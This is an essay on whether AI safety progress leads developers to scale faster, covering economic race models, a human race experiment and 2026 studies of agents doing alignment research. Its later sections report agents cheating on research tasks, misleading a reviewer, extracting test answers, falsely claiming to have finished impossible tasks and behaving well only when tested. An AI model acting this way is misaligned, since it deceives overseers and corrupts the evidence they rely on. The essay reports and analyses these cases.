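The offset share describes how a developer responds to a gain, and is a poor guide to how much risk the developer is running. The steadily overconfident developer from earlier always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and no cap, it picks C = 3 when S is 2, and its true chance of survival is 22 percent, compared with 61 percent for an accurate developer. When S doubles to 4, it picks C = 7 and its chance falls to 17 percent. Yet its offset share is about 120 percent, lower than the accurate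 developer's 178 percent.

Errors about the new technique itself have a different effect. Suppose the developer correctly believes that S is 2, and a technique then raises it to 4. If the developer thinks S has risen to 6, it picks C = 5 and survival drops from 61 to 29 percent. If it thinks S has risen only to 3, it picks C = 2 and survival stays at 61 percent, so it gives back the whole safety gain even though it noticed only half of the improvement. It keeps some of the gain only if it underrates the technique even more. For example, if it thinks S is 2.5, it picks C = 1.5 and survival rises to 69 percent.

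One commenter on the essay thought that a company's leaders and outside safety researchers disagree mainly about how large the risk is. The commenter doubted that asking how much risk each would accept for a given benefit would distinguish the two groups. Trammell thought that their values differ too, but accepted that their beliefs about the risk could be the bigger difference.

### Are developers holding back at all?

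The main reply to Trammell's model came from a reader who saw no restraint among developers, which in the model would mean that C is already at its limit. Developers would then have no restraint to relax when safety improves, so safety work would lower risk in the usual way, as in the bottom rows of the table.

The same reader also argued that a lot of technical safety work helps people learn how large the risks are, as well as reducing them. Suppose S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, so it picks C = 3 and has a 22 percent chance of survival. If a study corrects the mistake, the developer picks C = 1 and the chance rises to 61 percent, even though no system has become safer at a given level of capability. The reader expected this to matter most in a future where developers are holding back, because the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to press ahead. Research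 that helps everyone reach similar estimates of the risk would make such an outlier less likely.

This is a good argument for research that uncovers dangers. It is a weaker argument for safety research in general, because developers can also learn that the danger is smaller than they feared. If S is really 4 but a developer believes it is 2, the developer picks C = 1 and has a 78 percent chance of survival. Once the developer learns the true value, it picks C = 3, and its chance of survival falls to 47 percent.

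Trammell thought restraint might come later, if developers became able to build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk. They would then have a reason to stay far below their limit, and each safety gain would give them a reason to move closer to it. If most safety work was informing people about risk, he was glad, and he thought risk compensation was a reason to keep it that way.

Events in 2026 have strengthened Trammell's side of the exchange. Some developers paused training over safety concerns. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains as slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. It is now hard to argue that fear of an accident never restrains a developer. If a company stops training until new safeguards are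 ready, finishing those safeguards sooner also lets training restart sooner.

But compensation is strong only when developers build much less than they would if safety were no concern, and a short pause may leave only a small gap between the two. Suppose the cap is 3, k is 1 and S is 3.8, so the developer picks C = 2.8. If S then rises to 12, the developer moves up to the cap, but survival improves from 48 to 78 percent, and the offset share is only about 4 percent. Brief pauses would fit this case better than the one in which safety work backfires. If developers followed Amodei's advice for years, the gap could become much wider, and safety research would have much more influence on how fast they scale.

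### Which safety work would a developer offset least?

Trammell suggests that people who want to maximise the chance of survival choose safety work that developers will find hard to offset. One example is work where a long time passes before anyone can respond with more capability, because the whole gain remains until then. This favours research whose benefits a developer can spend only on a larger training run over research that lets it loosen a usage limit next week. But a developer that expects a gain can order its chips in advance, so the delay may be much shorter than it looks.

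Trammell also suggests work that developers will underrate. Consumers seem to react to what they hear about a risk. Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues found in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* that information affecting how risky people think food is makes them less vigilant. But Trammell notes that a safety technique usually does nothing until a developer knows about it and adopts it. Developers are unlikely to adopt a technique they think barely works. Also, in the earlier numbers, the developer that noticed only half of the improvement still gave back all of the gain.

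Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives different advice based on a similar worry. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while it has safety problems they understand. Solving those problems leads them to deploy sooner and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand, so Dai thinks it is better to make obscure problems visible. In Trammell's terms, making them visible lowers a developer's estimate of S, bringing it closer to the truth. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai adds that convincing decision-makers that there are probably serious problems they cannot see might be even more useful.

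Several people replied that leaders often deploy systems despite problems that everyone can see. One doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was poor. If so, improving that document would make the model safer without bringing its release forward. Dai answered a similar objection by narrowing the claim to problems likely to hold up deployment. This is a better test than whether people can see the problem, and Trammell's model also implies it, since solving a problem lets a developer go ahead sooner only if the developer was waiting for the solution.

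*The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) presents a model in which rules that make each accident less harmful to the person involved increase the harm to others, while rules that make accidents rarer reduce it. The model fits the HANS device in NASCAR, which protected the driver in a crash and was followed by more danger to spectators. It doesn't fit the Munich taxis, where anti-lock brakes were supposed to prevent accidents and the drivers gave back the whole benefit. Nor does it fit Trammell's case, where S only makes catastrophe rarer and the developer can still give back more than the whole gain.

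Hoy and Polborn more usefully distinguish measures that soften accidents from measures that prevent them. In their model, softening accidents always makes people less careful, but preventing them can make people more or less careful, depending on whether the measure makes care more or less worthwhile. Rumble strips at the edge of a road wake a drowsy driver, so they make it less important to stop for a rest. Better brakes might make it more worthwhile to pay attention, because an alert driver can do more with them. Hoy and Polborn call the brakes example only plausible, and the Munich drivers are evidence against it. By the same reasoning, a monitoring tool that works only when staff investigate its alarms should encourage more care than a filter that works unattended.

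Trammell's most promising suggestion is to make the less capable systems safer without doing the same for the more capable ones. Most safety work does the reverse, because the least capable systems are already safe and have little room to improve. In the model, the developer with k = 1 and S = 4 plans a system with C = 3 and has a 47 percent chance of survival. Suppose researchers find a technique that makes systems twice as safe, as if S were 8, but only up to C = 2. The developer then becomes more cautious and drops back to C = 2, because a 78 percent chance of surviving with a slightly less valuable system is now the better bet.

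The developer benefits from the technique only if it knows where the technique stops working. If it believes the technique works at every level, it picks C = 7, where the technique does nothing, and its chance of survival is 17 percent. AI-assisted alignment research could easily lead to this mistake. Anthropic's agents developed their training methods on known faults in existing models, where researchers could check the results. A developer can't check in the same way whether a method will still work on a much stronger model until it has built one.

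Trammell also gives a reason to work on the most capable systems anyway. Developers already put a lot of effort into systems they are about to release, so an outsider's work on those is more likely to crowd out the company's own. Work on systems that are years away is less likely to do so, although it could also make a developer willing to build them.

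## How do rival developers respond when safety research improves?

The developer in Trammell's model has no competitors, so it gains only what its own system is worth. A developer with rivals also gains or loses customers depending on whether it is ahead. A catastrophe at one company could destroy the others, so competitors bear part of the risk when one developer moves faster. Economic models of such races differ on whether better safety research makes rivals speed up or gives them a reason to slow down.

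### Rivals that trade safety for performance

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled companies competing to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into a web app, explains it with a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. If it avoids a disaster, a company that accepts more risk can expect to have a more capable system and so a better chance of beating its rivals.

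After a safety breakthrough, a company can increase performance without taking more risk than before. If one company does this, its rivals fall behind unless they do the same, and competition can push risk back up to where it was before the breakthrough.

As with the capability cap in Trammell's model, companies keep the gain once they reach a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be worth buying. In one of the app's scenarios, total safety starts to rise only after alignment has become cheap enough for the companies to reach that boundary. Guest and co-authors (2023) use the term "dangerous valley" for the part of such a path where progress on safety is not yet enough to help.

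The two models differ on how bad the valley gets. In Trammell's model, the developer normally gives back more than the whole safety gain until it reaches its cap. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is highly unlikely to increase in practice, because in the rival model that requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and one particular rule for who wins the race. Nobody has measured the real curve, so it is hard to say which model is closer to it. The web app also leaves out the possibility that a safety technique pushes the performance boundary outwards, which would give even companies at the boundary some room to compensate.

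Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* has a more explicit model. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance, and if any firm causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize. A firm's odds of avoiding a disaster are

odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

where A is how productive safety work is, α is how well safety work scales with compute, and θ is how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. Performance is useful in this model only for beating somebody, so a firm without rivals would buy as little of it as possible.

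Suppose there are two identical firms, α, β and θ are all 0.5, and a firm that causes a disaster loses only the prize. Each firm starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them causes one is 19 percent. Researchers then find a technique that doubles A. If the firms did nothing differently, this would raise each firm's odds of avoiding a disaster from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1 and cut the joint risk to about 10 percent. But in the new solution, each firm cuts its safety compute by about 31 percent and buys about 12 percent more compute for performance. The joint risk ends at about 12 percent, so the firms' response cancels a quarter of the gain. Most of this is crowding out, since the cut in safety compute raises the risk far more than the extra performance does. The extra performance gets neither firm any closer to the prize, because both bought the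 same amount.

The paper itself examines a fall in the price of compute instead. For identical firms, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5 and firms double both uses of compute, their odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, the odds fall by 29 percent because the extra safety work doesn't offset the extra danger from the systems.

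AI-assisted research could work like cheap compute, because agents that can run alignment experiments can often run capability experiments too. Whether this makes rivals safer would then depend on θ, which nobody knows for frontier systems. The paper assumes that safety work scales with compute as performance does, but acknowledges that there is much less evidence of such scaling for safety.

Giving only one firm cheaper compute may also make a disaster more likely at first, because the firm uses the compute to compete harder. If its advantage becomes large enough, its rivals are practically unable to compete, and the firm can spend its resources on safety instead. In the model, a large enough lead can bring the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to 100%.

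### When would rivals slow down together?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, reaches a more hopeful result by letting firms watch each other and respond. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits.

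Racing means developing at full speed, which adds *a* to a firm's own profit growth and subtracts *b* from its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b*. Pacing means staying level with the threshold, which keeps the hazard at zero, but if both firms pace, profit growth slows to *g*(*a* − *b*).

Take the simplest case, where the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. For two firms that start level with the threshold, the value of all future profits, relative to today's, is

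pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(a − b))

racing: 1 ÷ (r − (a − b) + hazard)

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. Pacing pays at least as well as racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

If a − b is 0.04 a year and g is 0.5, the hazard must be at least 2 percent a year. If faster safety research raises g to 0.75, this cutoff falls to 1 percent, because firms that pace give up less growth.

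This inequality compares payoffs and does not determine what the firms will do. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, pacing is stable under the same condition, because a firm that broke away would start a race that is no more profitable for it than pacing. But racing may also be stable. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens would lose ground by slowing down, so it compares the hazard with its own full rate of profit growth, *a*. In the constant-hazard case, racing remains stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a. With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.06, the cutoffs are as follows.

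| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing is stable if yearly hazard is at least | Racing is stable if yearly hazard is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 1% |

At a hazard of 3 percent and a g of 0.5, firms could end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. When better safety research raises g to 0.75, racing is no longer stable. In this case, the improvement makes firms more cautious, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

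The result is weaker if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows with distance above it, which seems more realistic. Faster safety research still favours pacing, but racing firms also pull away from the threshold more slowly and so face less danger. If the hazard grows slowly enough with distance, racing remains stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Besides raising the threshold, safety research could make it less dangerous to exceed, perhaps through better containment of misbehaving systems. In the constant-hazard case, this favours racing. Suppose g is 0.5 and an improvement cuts the yearly hazard above the threshold from 3 percent to 1.5. Two firms that were already racing are now half as likely to cause a disaster. Two firms that were pacing at no risk are now below the 2 percent cutoff, so they start to race, and their risk rises from zero to 1.5 percent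 a year.

### What if the firms misjudge the threshold?

Pacing firms develop AI exactly as fast as safety improves. If the rate of safety progress, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, they develop 50 percent faster and the hazard stays at zero. The entire gain goes to speed. This does no harm in the model, because anything at or below the threshold is perfectly safe and a safety margin would add nothing.

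Real developers would have to estimate the threshold, and with no safety margin, any overestimate would put them above it. Suppose both firms place it slightly too high and the hazard above the true threshold is a constant 3 percent a year. They believe they face no danger, but have about a 26 percent chance of a disaster within ten years. The risk persists because the firms keep moving at the same speed as the threshold and never fall back below it.

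Overestimating the speed of safety research becomes more dangerous over time. Suppose the firms think g is 0.75 when it is really 0.5, and the yearly hazard rises by 2 percentage points for each year's worth of full-speed development above the threshold. After ten years, they are 2.5 years' worth of development above the threshold, and the chance that a disaster has already happened is 22 percent. After twenty years, that chance is 63 percent. The hidden mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues warn of in AI-assisted research could easily cause this overestimate.

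The hazard depends only on whichever firm is further ahead, so one firm that overestimates the threshold can endanger the other, even if the other's estimate is correct.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that abandons pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

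With the numbers above, g at 0.75 and a discount rate of 5 percent, pacing can hold with a lag of up to about 3.4 years if the hazard is 1.1 percent a year, just above the cutoff. At a hazard of 2 percent, the limit is about 46 years. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is barely worthwhile. These rates are slow for the AI industry. If profits, discounting and hazard all moved ten times as fast, the 3.4-year limit would shrink to about 4 months, which is a plausible gap between finishing a model and releasing it.

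When progress is hidden, racing also remains a possible outcome at every level of hazard, though the paper uses a weaker test of stability for this version. The paper suggests that developers could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their internal progress. Rivals would then notice a breakaway sooner, so breaking away would be less attractive.

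*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops can never restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. However good their information is, the same thing happens if each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

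### A race with numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

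In the main scenario, racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set a single share for all labs, chosen to maximise their combined value, they would finish in 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. They would put almost no compute into capability research and rely mainly on the growth of their chip supply.

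The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, and sets the advantage of finishing early at the level that makes racing labs choose that share. Another assumption is that compute doubles every six months. The model estimates how much labs would slow down under a common rule if these assumptions hold. It is not evidence that a real race would take 18 months or end badly. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

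Competition speeds up these labs in two ways. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it can take the prize from the others by finishing first. If finishing first brought no advantage, labs would put 0.33 percent of compute into capability research and the risk would be 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the figures would be 3.1 percent and 33 percent. When both effects are present, labs put 50 percent of compute into capability research and the risk is 75 percent, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more relative weight to every advantage of speed.

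Gan also tests what happens if every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety research instead of 5 percent. The risk falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. But the labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves none for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 46 percent according to the model's equations. The extra capability research therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk that the safety requirement would otherwise have produced. It might have cancelled more if the labs had not run out of compute.

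Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25 percent more knowledge and labs didn't change their behaviour, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But racing labs respond by raising their capability research to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tries, the labs' response offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

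Labs respond the opposite way when safety research starts out less productive. At three quarters of the main scenario's productivity, they race as fast as they can, putting 95 percent of compute into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. Raising productivity to the main scenario's level would cut the risk to about 81 percent if they kept racing at that speed. Instead, they cut capability research to 50 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 75 percent. The offset share is about minus 80 percent, meaning the labs' response nearly doubles the benefit. Labs slow down because a month of delay is worth more when safety researchers learn more in it. Once researchers learn fast enough, there is less danger left for another month to remove, and labs speed up again.

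This is a good reason to doubt any single offset share for AI, since the sign can change even within one model of the same three labs. It also connects the pacing game with the safety-performance models. Labs have less reason to race when better safety research makes waiting more useful, and more reason when it makes waiting less necessary.

The labs in this model choose a research share once and keep it. They can't slow down in response to a rival's slowdown, or make the threat that keeps pacing stable in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which is to race if a rival doesn't slow down. The model may therefore make cooperation look harder than it is. It does let two labs choose their shares knowing that the third has committed to a slower pace. If one lab cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent.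 That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

Almost all the work on this question is theoretical. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

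In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and a tied pair split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

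The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found almost no difference between the two groups, whose average rates of unsafe play were 0.03 standard deviations apart. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group, added later, chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

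If the three groups represent a technology becoming safer, players did not change their behavior when the maximum risk fell from 90 to 60 percent, so they kept the benefit. When it fell to 10 percent, they took more risks, which offset some of the benefit. This fits a mild form of risk compensation that starts only when the danger becomes small. The test is indirect, however, because each player saw only one level of risk, so none experienced an improvement.

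The rival's last move mattered more than the difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players who had just made a safe move had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development next if their rival had just chosen it. They may have been responding to the rival, or some pairs may have played more dangerously throughout. In a second analysis that accounted for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

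The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had made safe choices. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant in a version that left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers had not planned any of these tests before collecting the data.

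The experiment supports the view that people in a race pay attention to their rival and respond weakly to the size of the risk. It can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival. Reckless players also risked only their own winnings. AI developers in the models above endanger one another, so unlike these players, they have a reason to ignore part of the risk.

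## How large are the alignment gains from AI help so far?

The economic models assume an improvement of known size, such as a technique that makes safety work twice as productive, but nobody knows how much AI agents have improved alignment research. Researchers have measured how much an AI model's scores on tests of bad behaviour improve when agents design its training, which is a narrower question.

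The Claude agents mentioned at the start come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026. They gave the agents ten faults to fix, one at a time.

| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
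| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something under pressure that it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
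| Reward hacking | Exploits the way it is scored instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The researchers matched each fault with a small, openly available model that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and waited for another copy of Claude to approve the code. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the scores with the other agents. The rules banned training on the test questions and copying answers from a stronger model.

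The main measure was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If training raises a model's honesty score from 40 to 85 percent, it closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 percent of the gap. The researchers measured each fault with three to five tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one test.

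Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the model also improved on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted when another AI system invented new scenarios to provoke the fault. They did not generalise when agents optimised for a single test instead of several.

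### What the fixes cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each check used only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten drops in instruction following that way.

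Anthropic's announcement nevertheless claims that the agents fixed all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". The preprint says only that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities. Its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also leaves out the word "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that people already know how to test for.

Unlike RLHF, these methods seem to make models slightly less useful, so if a developer adopted them and then scaled faster, capability spillover would be an unlikely explanation. A developer might also decline to use a method that makes its product worse at following instructions, in which case there would be no safety gain that could allow faster scaling.

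### Agents compared with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to design a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

The setup favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. People submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which also gave them more chances to score well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Anthropic announced that agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and humans closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better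 than the best human proposal.

The agents were cheap to run, though, at about $4 an hour each, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the training chips, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. So the study is good evidence that agents can quickly search known kinds of solution when there is a score to improve, but much weaker evidence that they can work out what to measure.

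### A test on a frontier model

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65 percent of the safety gap across the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

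Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The preprint makes the smaller claim that the 2,400 training examples were a hundredth to a thousandth of the number used in published procedures for other models. It also warns that the result covers only these ten faults and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

The experiment found a faster method for getting most of the way to the safety of Anthropic's existing model, but it did not produce a safer one. If alignment training was holding up a release, a developer could use such a method to release the model earlier at about the same level of risk. AI-assisted alignment research would then speed up development, but this would not be risk compensation, because there would have been no reduction in risk to offset.

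### Other results from 2026

An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had agents work on how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, a problem that matters more in the long term. Researchers imitate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They measure how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability the student recovers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

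Anthropic has since learned that Claude can cheat in research by extracting test answers from a remote system and reporting only its best results. A score of 97 percent therefore needs careful checking before anyone treats it as a solution.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that retrains models to remove a given safety fault with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak more than methods that did not adapt to their results. As in the other two projects, people had already chosen the problem and defined what counted as success.

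### From test scores to catastrophic risk

None of these studies measured how far risk fell. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, and its agents remove 80 percent of the danger from the ten faults. The total risk falls to 3 percent if those faults account for half of it, but only to 4.6 percent if they account for a tenth. The test scores would be the same in both cases, but the reduction in risk that could be traded for faster scaling would be five times as large in the first.

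Tests of this size also miss rare failures. The safety tests in the August study had about 200 questions on average, and a model that passed all 200 could still fail up to 1.5 percent of the time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. A fault that occurs once in a million decisions would have occurred about a thousand times that month, but would almost certainly not show up in 200 questions.

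A fix may also not last when developers train the model extensively on other tasks, such as coding. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would. A model may also behave well only when it recognises a test. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the researchers tried to guard against this by rejecting any solution that made the model more suspicious that it was being tested.

Anthropic has already missed a serious problem despite good test results. After its models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It also found that biased reasoning, one of the faults that contributed to the incidents, had become less common in its newer models, and it gave some evidence that better training was the reason. Its models may therefore have been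 getting safer even though its pre-release tests were a poor measure of the remaining danger.

### How automated research could produce false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem could get worse as agents take over more of the research. Before deploying each new model, a developer would use evidence that earlier models helped produce to estimate the chance that the new model is secretly pursuing its own goal. That estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

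Some research tasks have answers that experts can check, such as a proof or a piece of code. Others need judgement, and human judgement is systematically poor on some of those, such as deciding what a test in a safe setting implies about a dangerous one. Reviewers will miss many of an agent's errors on these tasks.

Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals its purpose, so the model under test can recognise the test. Later research may rely on far more studies than people can read, or on arguments they cannot follow. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time.

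A set of individually sound studies can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies find a new model safe, and each would wrongly pass a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would pass a dangerous model is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them all pass the model, the chance is at least 1 in 20. A developer that overlooked this possibility would greatly underestimate the risk, and adding more studies that rely on the same assumption would not help.

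Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment they may surface only when a developer deploys a dangerous model. The paper contrasts this with research that fails to find a solution, where the developer knows that it has failed. That developer can stop scaling until it has something better, whereas a convincing but mistaken assessment would give it a reason to continue. The more willing a developer is to scale after a favorable assessment, the more damage the mistake does.

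A developer that relies on automated research should therefore use only part of its estimated alignment gain to scale faster, and look for evidence that doesn't come from the same family of models that did the research.

This argument applies only partly to the August study. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had tests, so that the agents' success did not depend on human opinion. They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method. But Claude Opus 4.8 was used both to run the agents and to look for cheating, so it may have missed the tricks that the agents were best at hiding.

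Bowkis and colleagues would place this study at an early stage of automation, where people still set the targets and judge what the results mean. They mainly warn about what happens when agents take over those tasks too.

### Does AI help safety research as much as other AI research?

Developers also use agents to make models more capable. If agents speed up capability research more than safety research, a developer could lose safety margin even while its alignment methods improve.

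Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic estimated this from internal records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

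Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, drew on internal data about the company's code. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It adds that the real productivity gain is unclear, since more code does not necessarily mean more research. Neither the code figures nor the index separates safety work from capability work.

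Anthropic's compute figures separate safety work from other research, but only for one week in July 2026. Safety work received about 6 percent of the compute for AI research, and about 12 percent of the compute for AI research that was driven by AI. If the AI-driven research is part of the total, then the share of compute that went to AI-driven work was about twice as high for safety as for other research. Safety researchers at Anthropic therefore seem to rely on agents more heavily than their colleagues do. But other research still received about seven times as much AI-driven compute as safety did, because safety gets so little of the total.

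These figures depend on what the company counts as safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples. It adds that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, so 6 percent of the compute may represent a larger share of the effort. Compute is an input to research and doesn't measure how much safer the results are.

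Agents will probably help capability research more than alignment research, because a capability researcher can train a model, score it and try again, and the score is usually close to what the researcher wants. Alignment researchers have reliable scores for only some of their problems, and all ten faults in the August study were problems of that kind. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when models work on a task for days, which would make each experiment much slower. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

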